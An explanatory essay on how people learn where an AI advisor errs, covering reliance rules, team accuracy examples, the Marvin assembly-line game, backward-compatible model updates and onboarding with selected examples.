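# How people learn an AI's error patterns: onboarding before use, learning during use, and the effect on team accuracy

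## Mental models of AI errors and team accuracy

In AI-advised decision making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a dermatologist might see a program's verdict beside a photograph of a mole, or a judge might read a statistical risk score before ruling. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a repeating cycle. In each round, the AI makes a recommendation, the person accepts or overrides it, and the team receives a reward that depends on the decision. The reward lets the person learn when to trust the AI.

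When people work with an AI, each is meant to catch the other's mistakes, but teams often fall short of that. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, teams beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI by itself, teams averaged 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two partners, so on average they did not reach what researchers call synergy, where a team beats both partners. The experiments include creative work as well as accept-or-override decisions, so the averages are a loose guide to any one setting. In accept-or-override decisions, a team can fail because the person doesn't know which recommendations to override.

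### How often the AI errs, and where

A person can know an AI's overall reliability, meaning how often it is right across all cases, without knowing which kinds of cases it gets wrong. For example, knowing that a program is right 80% of the time gives them no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another.

Bansal and colleagues call the location of an AI's errors the error boundary. They define it as a function that takes a case and the AI's answer, and returns true if the answer is right and false if it is wrong. In their example, a program predicts which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days. Suppose it errs on every young patient with low blood pressure and on nobody else. Then one sentence can describe the error boundary, and a doctor who knows that sentence knows exactly when to ignore the program. Real systems seldom have such simple error boundaries, so a looser term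 is also useful. An error region is a group of cases that someone can describe and in which the AI is wrong unusually often, though perhaps not always.

A person's mental model of the AI's errors is their belief about which cases the AI will get right. Formally, it is the same kind of function as the error boundary, but its inputs are the features the person can see, which may differ from those the AI uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips their medication even though this isn't in the electronic record.

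This is a narrow use of the term "mental model". Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, define it more broadly as an internal representation of a system that people build through interaction, influenced by their earlier knowledge and expectations. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies that tried to elicit such representations and found that researchers define and measure them in many different ways. Some ask how people think the system works inside, and others ask how people expect it to behave. Someone could understand well how a neural network is built without knowing which patients it gets wrong.

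A person's mental model of an AI affects accuracy only through what the person does. Their rule for accepting or overriding the AI on a given case is their reliance rule. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) calls it a rejector, and *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) calls it an integrator. Both papers treat the rule as a formal version of the mental model, which is mathematically convenient, but people don't always act on their beliefs. A person may be sure that the AI is weak on a certain kind of case and still accept its answer because it is late in the day.

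Everyone starts with some rule, called their prior, before any teaching or experience with this AI. A reasonable guess at its form, from the 2022 paper, is that people hand a case to the AI when their own chance of getting it wrong passes some threshold. Priors can also come from other tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different accuracy in each task. People carried over part of their estimate of the AI's accuracy when the task changed. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their opening estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. These estimates were of overall reliability, so the experiment doesn't show whether beliefs about where the AI makes errors carry over in the same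 way.

### Team accuracy in one line

Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct. For any single case, let r be 1 if the person accepts the recommendation and 0 if they override it. Let a be 1 if the AI is right, and let h be 1 if the person alone would be right. Team accuracy is then the average, over all cases, of

r·a + (1 − r)·h

The team is right when the person accepts a correct recommendation from the AI or overrides the AI with a correct answer of their own. Mozannar and colleagues (2022) express this as a loss to minimise, counting the AI's errors where the person defers and the person's own errors everywhere else. The formula simplifies by treating the person's own answer as fixed, though seeing a recommendation might well change how they think about the case.

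Training a person to work with a given AI does not change a. It could improve h by making the person better at the task itself, but teaching someone the AI's error pattern is meant to improve r.

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the AI gets 80 right. All 20 of its errors fall in a region of 25 cases, so it gets 5 of those 25 right and all 75 of the others. The person alone is right 70% of the time both inside and outside the region. The table gives the expected number of correct decisions under several reliance rules.

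| Reliance rule | Cases overridden | AI errors accepted | Correct advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override everything | 100 | 0 | 80 | 70 |
| Accept everything | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Override 25 cases at random | 25 | 15 | 20 | 77.5 |
| Override exactly the region | 25 | 0 | 5 | 92.5 |
| Override the region and 25 other cases | 50 | 0 | 30 | 85 |
| Override only 10 of the region's cases, 8 of them AI errors | 10 | 12 | 2 | 85 |

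The best simple rule gives 92.5 correct decisions, made up of the AI's 75 correct answers outside the region and 70% of the 25 cases inside it. That is 12.5 more than accepting every AI answer, with the same AI and the same human skill. Someone who knew exactly which cases the AI gets wrong would reach 94, because they would also keep the AI's 5 correct answers inside the region.

A person who knows only the overall reliability can't get any of this gain. If they know that the AI is right 80% of the time and they are right 70% of the time, their best policy is to accept every AI answer, which gives 80% accuracy. If they reason that the AI needs correcting now and then and override 25 of 100 cases at random, accuracy drops to 77.5%. Overriding the right 25 cases gives 92.5%.

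How often a person accepts an AI's recommendations is therefore a poor guide to team accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an extreme case. If an AI is right two thirds of the time and people accept two thirds of its recommendations, team accuracy can range from 33.3% to 100%. It is 100% if every override corrects an error, and 33.3% if every override replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

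The two rules that score 85 correspond to mental models that are wrong in opposite ways. The over-general model covers the whole region plus 25 cases outside it, so a person who holds it never accepts an AI error but rejects 30 correct recommendations. The over-narrow model covers only part of the region, so a person who holds it accepts 12 errors. Bansal and colleagues describe both kinds of mistake and call the narrow one over-fitted. In the example, each model leads to 7.5 fewer correct decisions than the best simple rule, but the team still does better than either partner alone, so a rough mental model can be well worth having.

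The standard names for the two failures are overreliance, accepting the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance, overriding it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses essentially those definitions and warns that high acceptance of an accurate AI may be mere compliance. Counting the two kinds of error can mislead, though. The person who overrides 25 cases at random accepts 15 AI errors, and would have got 10.5 of those decisions right alone. They also override 20 correct recommendations and get 6 of those decisions wrong. These counts suggest that their main problem is overreliance and that they should override more. But overriding more cases at random would lower their number of correct decisions toward 70, while accepting every recommendation would raise it to 80.

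In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) noticed this contradiction in published experiments and proposed a way around it. They split a team's shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and the loss from following it on the wrong cases, called discrimination loss. Telling people the AI's overall reliability can help with the first loss. Discrimination loss is the part that a better mental model of the AI's errors could reduce.

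*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person, the person switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. People were therefore only slightly able to tell good advice from bad, and they mostly kept their own first answer either way. With those switching rates, the team in the worked example scores about 75.4, below the 80 that anyone could get by accepting all the AI's answers. Greater willingness to take advice could raise the score to 80, but going higher requires the person to know something about where the AI's errors are. Where the AI also explained its answers, the study found no clear overall improvement in people's ability to tell good advice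 from bad.

Knowing the error region improves team accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the AI there. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues derive the best rule for a person who is equally accurate on every case and knows how reliable each recommendation is. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one loses β, and solving the case oneself subtracts a further λ for effort. The person should accept the AI's recommendation when its chance of being right is at least p − λ/(1 + β), where p is the person's own accuracy. If λ is zero, the person should accept whenever the AI is at least as likely to be right as they are. In the worked example, the AI is right 20% of the time inside the region and the person 70%, so the person should override it there, and the gain is 25 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 12.5. If the person were also right only 20% of the time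 in the region, the gain would be zero even with a perfect mental model of the AI's errors.

### Why it matters when the learning happens

Every score in the table assumes that the person follows the rule from the first case. Someone who has to discover the region while working through the cases will score lower. Suppose they accept everything for the first 50 cases, then have seen enough outcomes to work out the region and override exactly there. They get 40 of the first 50 right and, on average, 46.25 of the remaining 50. Their total is 86.25, so they achieve half of the possible gain over accepting everything.

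In a session of only 20 cases, this person shows no gain. They score 16, the same as somebody who never learns, whereas knowing the region from the start would have given 18.5, or 92.5%. Over 1,000 cases, they average about 91.9%, which is close to that level. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that the typical experiment in this field has one session with a median of 30 cases, no practice, and no outcome feedback, meaning that people aren't told the correct answer after each decision. The imaginary learner would still be accepting everything when such a session ended. Without the feedback, it's hard to see how they would ever find the region by themselves.

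The figure of fifty cases is invented, but learning is still likely to be slow, because people learn an AI's error patterns from its errors and a good AI makes few of them. In the example, a person sees about 4 errors in 20 cases. If the AI were right 98% of the time, they would see one error every 50 cases on average.

Onboarding is anything that teaches a person about the AI before their decisions count, whether through descriptions, lessons or practice cases. It lets people learn before the work starts, and a teacher can fill the practice with errors that would take weeks to appear on the job. How much a person can gain depends on what they already expect of the AI. Someone who would have accepted all of its advice can gain 12.5 correct decisions per 100, and someone who would have ignored it can gain 22.5. Mozannar and colleagues' 2023 method accounts for this by looking for lessons that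 improve on what people would have done without teaching.

All this depends on the lessons being right and on people applying them. If onboarding leaves a person with the over-general model and they never revise it, they score 85% throughout. The untaught learner starts far behind but catches up after about 83 cases and reaches 86.25% by case 100. A slightly wrong lesson is therefore better than no lesson for short work but worse for long work, unless the person keeps learning after the training ends.

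### Where the contrast comes from

People can learn an AI's error patterns through onboarding before they use it or through using it, which researchers also call test-time interaction. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) argued for onboarding that teaches people with selected examples. In their related-work section, they contrasted this with the 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues, where they wrote that the mental model was "formed through test time interaction rather than through an onboarding stage."

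Mozannar and colleagues' remark is about how Bansal and colleagues designed their study. Bansal and colleagues wanted to see how people's mental models develop and how the shape of the error boundary affects this, so they had people play a game in which they learned the AI's errors from the results of their own decisions. Nobody in the comparison was taught where the errors fell, so the study can't show that onboarding fails or that it would have worked better. Mozannar and colleagues were identifying a gap they meant to fill, and didn't claim that the study showed either. Their next sentence makes a similar point about the accept-or-solve theory with the threshold rule, which assumes that the person already has a perfect mental model and so involves no learning.

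Elsewhere in the paper, they write that a person's mental model of an AI comes either from a description of the AI or from earlier interaction with it. In a longer version with the same title, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) explain why people need this model in addition to the AI's messages. Two AIs might send a person exactly the same message about a case. If the person knows that one of them errs far more often, they should treat the messages differently, but they can't learn about that difference from the message itself.

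The distinction between onboarding and learning during use is also less sharp than the wording suggests, since practice cases with feedback also involve interaction. They count as onboarding because mistakes on them have no real consequences and because someone other than the user can choose the cases.

### Learned, correct, acted on

Suppose a team in the worked example scores 86.25 when it could have scored 92.5. The person may have found the region late, or they may have known it from the first case but overridden the AI on only half of the cases where they should have. Both lead to exactly the same score. A person with an over-general model would score 85. These people need different kinds of help, but their final scores are nearly identical. So for every experiment, it's worth asking whether people learned a mental model at all, whether it was correct, and whether they acted on it.

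It is hard to establish whether people learned anything. In the experiment with grammar, travel and image questions, people reported after every case how accurate they expected the AI to be. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed those 7,200 reports and found that 67.3% did not change after feedback. People may not have been learning, but they may equally have rounded their answers or changed their opinion too little to move the slider. They could also have learned a lot about where the errors fall without changing their answer, since the question was only about how often the AI erred.

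A person's mental model of an AI can be wrong even when every observation behind it was accurate, because people have to generalize from what they saw to cases they haven't seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people making such generalizations about language models across 79 tasks. The generalizations followed consistent, predictable patterns but did not always match the models' actual strengths. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the cases people chose to give them.

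Some people know the region where the AI makes errors but don't use that knowledge. To identify them, a researcher needs a record of their beliefs that is separate from their decisions, such as a written rule, and has to check each decision against it. Many experiments record only the final answers, which makes it hard to tell whether people ignored a good lesson or never learned it.

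## The assembly-line game: learning during use

A team's score can rise because people have learned where the AI errs or because they have got better at the task. To rule out the second explanation, Bansal and colleagues used a game in which nobody can get better at the task.

CAJA is a game set on an assembly line. In each round, an object such as a small red circle comes down the line, and the player decides whether it is defective. An AI named Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept the recommendation or override it by pressing a "compute" button, which always produces the right answer. The player then sees the result and the reward.

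The game generates the right answers at random, so practice doesn't help a player recognise a defective object. But Marvin's errors follow a pattern. For example, it might be wrong about every blue, square object and right about all the others. Players aren't told the pattern, but they can discover it because it depends on features they can see, such as colour, shape and size. In the formula for team accuracy, the compute button fixes h at 1 and the game's settings fix a, so a player can improve only r.

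### Why accepting pays only above 80%

Players gain 4 cents when they accept correct advice and lose 16 cents when they accept wrong advice. Overriding pays nothing, whether or not Marvin was right. If Marvin has a chance q of being right about an object, accepting its answer earns on average

4q − 16(1 − q) = 20q − 16 cents.

The expected payoff from accepting is positive only when q is above 0.8. Bansal and colleagues made the penalty four times the reward to imitate high-stakes work, where a mistake does far more harm than a correct decision does good. The threshold rule from their 2020 paper gives the same answer. In units of 4 cents, a correct decision earns 1, a wrong one loses 4, and computing takes effort worth 1. A player who is always right when they compute should accept when q is at least 1 − 1/(1 + 4), or 0.8.

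If Marvin is right 80% of the time, as it was at the start of a companion experiment described below, a player who accepts everything earns nothing on average, as does one who always computes. A player who overrides exactly the error region earns 4 cents in 80 of every 100 rounds, or $3.20. Knowing only Marvin's overall reliability therefore doesn't help a player earn more.

"Team performance" in this study means the score, not team accuracy. A player who always presses compute makes no mistakes, so their team accuracy is 100%, but they score zero. The 4 cents they miss represent the time they would have saved by trusting Marvin. Team accuracy drops only when a player accepts one of Marvin's errors.

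### How players found the rule

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version of the game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They compared each player's reward in every round with what someone who knew the error boundary would have earned. The difference, called regret, is 16 cents when a player accepts an error and 4 cents when they override correct advice. Average regret fell over the rounds, so players gradually learned when to override.

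One player's record shows how this can happen. Each object had three visible features, and Marvin was wrong about small circles. After accepting a wrong answer, the player started to override Marvin on small red circles. They then lost money on several small blue circles before learning to override on those too, but made another mistake on a small red one. After that, they treated all small circles alike and played perfectly. Most of their mistakes came before round 45. Experiments in this field have a median of 30 cases, so a typical one would have ended before this player learned the rule.

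The player's early guesses were too narrow. A single error on a small red circle fits seven rules: Marvin might be wrong about small things, red things, circles, any two of these combined, or only small red circles. Three of the seven also cover small blue circles. If all seven are equally likely, Marvin has only a 57% chance of being right about a small blue circle, well under the 80% needed to make accepting worthwhile. Earlier rounds may have ruled out some of the rules, but a broad guess is generally better because an unnecessary override costs 4 cents and an accepted error costs 16.

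A player cannot tell from the score that a guess is too broad, because overriding earns nothing whether or not Marvin was right. The player can discover the mistake only by comparing the computed answer with Marvin's.

This example describes one player, whose beliefs Bansal and colleagues inferred from the player's choices. The group averages probably overstate how well a typical person learns, because the researchers dropped the workers whose scores were in the bottom quarter, leaving about 19 of every 25. They did this to remove spam, but in a game where the score depends on learning the rule, someone who tries hard and fails can get the same score as someone who clicks at random. The averages are still good evidence that many people can learn the rule.

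### Which error boundaries are easy to learn

Two AIs can be equally accurate while one has errors that are much harder to learn. Bansal and colleagues varied the error boundary to find out why.

The researchers call a boundary parsimonious if it has a short description. "Red and square" is a single conjunction of two literals, where a literal is a feature with a particular value. "Red and square, or small and circular" has two conjunctions and is less parsimonious. Players scored higher when the boundary had one conjunction than when it had two. Some features may be more noticeable than others, so the researchers gave different players different versions of the same kind of rule, such as "blue and circular" in place of "red and square".

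Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features (which Bansal and colleagues call the task's dimensionality) rose. More features would make the task harder because they allow more possible rules. If every feature has two possible values, a rule made of one conjunction can require one value, require the other, or ignore the feature. With n features, that allows 3ⁿ − 1 rules, which is 26 for three features and 242 for five. Each additional feature roughly triples the number of rules a player might have to consider, even if the true rule stays the same.

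In an apparent exception, scores rose when the rule had more literals and the number of features was held constant. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors being more specific, but they write in the companion paper that boundaries with fewer literals are easier to learn. Both could be true, because the score depends on how much money players lose by not knowing the rule as well as on what they learn. If each value is equally common, "blue and square" covers a quarter of all objects and "small, blue and square" only an eighth. If Marvin's errors become rarer in the same proportion, a player who never finds the rule loses less money. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that longer rules are easier to learn.

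Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers consider how predictable a model's errors are when choosing between models. They suggest that a team can perform better with a slightly less accurate model if people can tell when it will fail.

AI tools sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people are less willing to use a tool when it fails at easy tasks than when it fails at hard ones. In the study, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three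 and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on simple diagrams and 25 cents when they were on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

People clearly responded to how often the tool failed, but it is harder to tell from average bids whether they learned where it failed. Someone who had noticed that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid little for those and a lot for complex ones, and these bids could cancel out in the average. Anthis and colleagues suggest that future experiments should vary how easy the error pattern is to learn, as the Marvin game did. Such comparisons are still uncommon. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a study in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, also raises this gap.

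### Errors on both sides of the boundary

In the experiments described so far, Marvin was wrong about every object in the error region and right about everything else. Real systems are less predictable, because an AI may rely on features the user can't see. Two cases may then look identical to the user, but the AI gets only one of them right. The outcome may also depend partly on chance. Bansal and colleagues call an error boundary stochastic if it separates errors from correct answers imperfectly.

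They tested several degrees of this. The payoffs imply these average gains, in cents, from accepting Marvin's advice on each side of the boundary.

| Error rate outside the region | Error rate inside the region | Gain from accepting outside | Gain from accepting inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4 | −16 |
| 0% | 85% | 4 | −13 |
| 0% | 70% | 4 | −10 |
| 15% | 85% | 1 | −13 |

The share of players choosing the best action rose to 100% over time when all the errors fell inside the region, but stayed close to 50% when errors also occurred outside it. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people find a two-sided boundary hard to learn.

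Errors outside the region can mislead players about where Marvin tends to fail. If 20 of every 100 objects lie in the region, and the error rate is 15% outside it and 85% inside, Marvin makes 12 errors outside and 17 inside. About 41% of the errors a player sees are then misleading, compared with none when the boundary is one-sided.

But the players also had much less reason to act on the rule. In every row of the table, the best policy is to accept outside the region and override inside it. In the two-sided game, however, accepting outside the region earns only 1 cent on average. Someone who knew the region perfectly would make 80 cents in 100 rounds, compared with $3.20 when the boundary is clean. A player who always pressed compute would give up those 80 cents but never risk a 16-cent loss.

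Players would also struggle to notice that accepting Marvin's answers outside the region earns money on average. Each accepted answer either gains 4 cents or loses 16, with a standard deviation of about 7 cents, so it would take around 200 accepted answers for an average gain of 1 cent to be two standard errors above zero. Players who never find the region do best by overriding everything, because Marvin is right only 71% of the time overall in this example.

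Weak incentives can't explain the whole result. Accepting inside the region costs 13 cents on average, the same as in the one-sided game with an 85% error rate, where players did learn. So the payoffs might explain why people overrode Marvin outside the region, but not why anyone would accept its advice inside. If players overrode almost always inside the region and about half the time outside, they probably knew the rule and saw little point in accepting, whereas equal rates on both sides would mean they hadn't found it. A smaller penalty would test this more cleanly. If accepting a wrong answer cost 4 cents, accepting would gain 2.8 cents on average outside the region and lose 2.8 inside, so players would have as much reason to learn when to accept as when to override.

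Another result has a similar problem. In the game with a 70% error rate inside the region, Bansal and colleagues point to rounds in which Marvin was right but fewer than half of the players trusted it. They take this as a sign that fuzzier boundaries make it harder to trust the AI and to learn when it errs. Some of this distrust was sensible, though, because overriding Marvin is the best choice for every object inside the region, including the 30% it gets right.

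### What is missing without an onboarding group

The Marvin experiments show that people can form a useful mental model of an AI's errors while using it. To test whether onboarding works better, researchers would need to add a group of players who read "Marvin is wrong about small circles" before the first round. Reading that sentence would presumably have saved the player described above most of those 45 rounds.

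An onboarding group would be even more informative in the two-sided game. If players who had been told the rule still chose the best action only half the time, the problem would be the incentives or players' unwillingness to follow the rule. If they did much better, the problem would be that players have trouble finding the rule on their own.

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison using a different task, a fast-paced surveillance mission that people carried out with an AI. Of the 60 participants, some read documentation about the AI beforehand, some trained alongside it, and some had no preparation. Both kinds of preparation helped people form sophisticated team strategies sooner. Those who read the documentation adopted the strategies fastest, but they also became more risk-averse, which kept them from reaching high scores.

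The game also makes learning unusually easy, because players get feedback within seconds and can always fall back on a perfect answer. A doctor using a program that predicts readmissions has to wait up to 30 days to find out whether it was right about a patient, and the doctor's own judgement is fallible. Learning in such a job is likely to take much longer than in the game.

### When the AI changes

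A mental model built through use can also go out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose program predicts readmissions with 95% accuracy. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, so the doctor is now more likely to make mistakes on this group.

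In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to what people have learned. They call an update locally compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the user trusted the AI and the old version was right. It is globally compatible if the new version is right in every case that the old one got right, regardless of what any particular user believes. Full compatibility is rare, so they also define a compatibility score:

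C = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version gets right)

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. The paper adds that the score is 0 if all the errors are new, but that doesn't follow from the formula. If an AI goes from 80% to 85% accuracy and all 15 of its errors per 100 cases are new, it still gets 65 of the 80 cases it used to get right, so the score is 0.81. In the doctor's case, the score can't fall below 93/95, or about 0.98, even if all the new program's errors are on patients whose predictions the doctor no longer checks. A high score should therefore give a user little reassurance unless the few new errors fall on cases where they are still careful.

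To measure the effect on teams, Bansal and colleagues had people play 150 rounds and updated Marvin after 75, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the error boundary stayed the same. A second group received a compatible update, which shrank the error region, for example from blue squares to small blue squares. A third received an incompatible update, which made Marvin wrong about some objects it had got right before. All three groups were compared with players whose Marvin never changed.

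The compatible update raised scores. Players who got the incompatible update did worse than those who kept the old, less accurate Marvin. Their performance dropped after the switch, then settled again as they learned the new boundary.

A worked example shows how large the drop can be. Suppose a player has learned the old region perfectly and overrides Marvin on the 20 objects in every 100 that fall inside it. An incompatible update then moves all of Marvin's errors, now 15 per 100, outside that region. If the player carries on as before, the results are as follows.

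| Version of Marvin | Marvin's accuracy | Team accuracy | Score per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 100% | $3.20 |
| Compatible update | 85% | 100% | $3.20 |
| Incompatible update | 85% | 85% | $0.20 |

With the incompatible update, the player accepts 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, so the losses nearly cancel the gains. The player also keeps overriding Marvin in the old region, where it no longer makes mistakes. Marvin is now 5 points more accurate, but the team is 15 points less accurate. With the compatible update, the player loses nothing by following the old rule and can reach $3.40 by learning the smaller region.

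The design of the experiment makes incompatible updates look especially bad. Someone who plays perfectly earns $2.55 in the last 75 rounds with the better Marvin and $2.40 without the update, so the update is worth at most 15 cents, while a single accepted error costs 16. In a longer game, the update could be worthwhile. If a player accepts six errors while relearning, and so loses 96 cents, an extra 0.2 cents per round would make up for it after 480 rounds. Those errors might be acceptable with a tool that people use every day, though probably not if each one harms a patient.

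Long experience with the old version can make relearning slower. Biswas and colleagues use a standard formula for how much a rational person should change their estimate of an AI's accuracy. The person starts with an estimate p₀, held as firmly as if it came from S earlier cases. After c correct answers and f errors, the new estimate is

(S·p₀ + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

Suppose a player starts with an estimate of 80% and S = 10, then sees Marvin get 15 large circles right. Their estimate for large circles is now 23/25, or 92%. If an update then makes Marvin wrong about all large circles, the player's estimate falls below 80% only after the fourth error, by which time they have lost 64 cents. A newcomer's estimate, starting from the same point, would fall below 80% after one error. This assumes the player thinks Marvin is unchanged. A player who knows about the update has good reason to give less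 weight to what they saw before it.

Real people may learn even more slowly. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues with grammar, travel and image questions, people's estimates of the AI's accuracy moved, on average, about half as far as the formula prescribes. Their reanalysis found that this average combines many reports that didn't change with others that moved nearly the full distance. The researchers selected the latter reports because they had moved, so they warn that the larger changes don't prove those people were reasoning like the formula.

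### Do ordinary updates break what people have learned?

Bansal and colleagues built the incompatible update into their game on purpose. To see whether ordinary training also produces such updates, they trained programs on three prediction tasks, first with 200 examples and then with 5,000. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a program ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

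| Prediction | Method | AUC before | AUC after | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

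All six programs got better at ranking cases but failed on a large share of the cases they used to get right. The most extreme result, 0.40 for deaths in hospital, means that the new version failed on 60% of the cases the old one got right. It could match the old version's accuracy only if the old version was right at most 62.5% of the time. AUC measures ranking, so it can rise while accuracy falls. This program may have become less accurate, which would make it a poor example of a better AI that breaks people's expectations.

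Bansal and colleagues also propose a way to train more compatible updates. Training normally minimises a loss L, which measures how wrong the program's predictions are. They add a second term:

total loss = L + λ·D

Here D equals L for cases that the old version got right and zero for all others. An error on a case the old version got right is therefore weighted by 1 + λ, so training more strongly favors keeping the old correct answers. As λ rose, compatibility at first improved with little loss of performance, but further improvements reduced performance more. The method protects all of the old correct answers equally and has no information about which ones users have come to rely on.

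Large language models are updated often, and the updates show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models from four families. They counted negative flips, which are questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. The share of old correct answers that flip equals 1 minus the compatibility score. When the Qwen model went from version 2.5 to 3, its accuracy on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the new version got 365 (29.3%) of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly wrong. It must have gained about 428 correct answers on other questions. On a set of school maths problems, where the old version was already right most of the time, the same update lost only 2.6% of the correct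 answers.

The high figure probably overstates the harm to a user's mental model. On multiple-choice questions, the flips were concentrated among answers in which the old model had low confidence, and some of those were presumably lucky guesses that nobody could have learned to rely on. The harm also depends on whether the lost answers have something in common that a user could recognise, which a count of flips doesn't measure.

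Developers can't easily warn users about the affected questions either. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that would identify negative flips, but no single signal worked best across all tasks and updates. On the same multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence identified the flips well among questions the old version had answered correctly, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.85. But nobody knows in advance which questions those are, and without that information the AUCs fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. This brought a clear gain in one of three trials, of 1.8 percentage points.

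*MUSCLE* (2024), an earlier paper, found even higher rates of negative flips, above 60% for some combinations of update and task. They were more common when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. The paper also describes a small add-on to the new model, trained for compatibility, that reduced negative flips while mostly preserving the performance gains.

People are not very good at noticing when an update has made an AI worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 participants corrected the moves of an AI agent in a simple board game. After each of five rounds of corrections, most of them compared the old agent with an updated one and chose which to keep. They had been told that updates could do harm. When the update made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, participants who watched both versions play on the board they had just been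 correcting chose the better version only 42.0% of the time. Those who watched both play on a board where the versions' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

Solomon and colleagues attribute the low figure to people's tendency to assume that their feedback helps. The participants may also have had misleading evidence. In a group that received every update automatically, the agent improved on the corrected board 74% of the time but improved overall only 65% of the time. At least 9% of those updates helped on the board that prompted them but not in general. Participants who watched such an update on that board would have seen a real improvement but were wrong to expect it on other boards. People who learn about a new version only through their daily work run the same risk, because they may not encounter the cases where it has become worse.

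## Teaching by selected examples before use

In the assembly-line game, players lost money on Marvin's mistakes and so learned where it failed. Mozannar and colleagues (2022) designed onboarding to teach people this before their decisions count. It gives them a few practice cases that show where the AI is strong and weak, and tells them after each one how they and the AI did.

They argue for onboarding partly because the alternatives have limits. One common alternative is to have the AI explain each answer. An explanation can help someone check an answer, but it doesn't show them how to weigh the AI's judgement against their own, and it can't account for things only they know. If it misrepresents how the AI works, it may also make people trust the AI too much. Written guidelines on when to rely on the AI would be more direct, but experts have to write them, and there is no standard way to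 do it.

Another alternative, called learning to defer, is to train software to decide case by case whether the AI or the person should answer. Mozannar and colleagues object that legal and accountability rules may bar an AI from making final decisions in high-stakes work. A person who sees every case can also catch errors that nobody expected. The software may also need retraining for each new expert, whereas onboarding teaches each expert to use the same AI.

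In the fuller version of the paper, Mozannar and colleagues put all the feedback into the training phase because they don't expect people to get any once an AI is in service. That is true of some jobs but not all, since a doctor, for example, does eventually find out which patients came back to hospital.

### A model of the learner

To choose good examples, a teacher has to predict what a person will conclude from each one. Mozannar and colleagues assume that people start with a prior and change it only for cases that resemble an example they have seen. For a new case z, the person's reliance rule is

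r(z) = the verdict of the taught examples near z, if there are any, and g₀(z) otherwise.

Here g₀ is the prior, and r = 1 means accepting the AI. An example is near z if its similarity to z exceeds a threshold γ, which can differ between examples. The paper calls γ a radius, although a higher value makes the region smaller. If z is near several examples, the result is a vote among them, weighted by their similarity to z.

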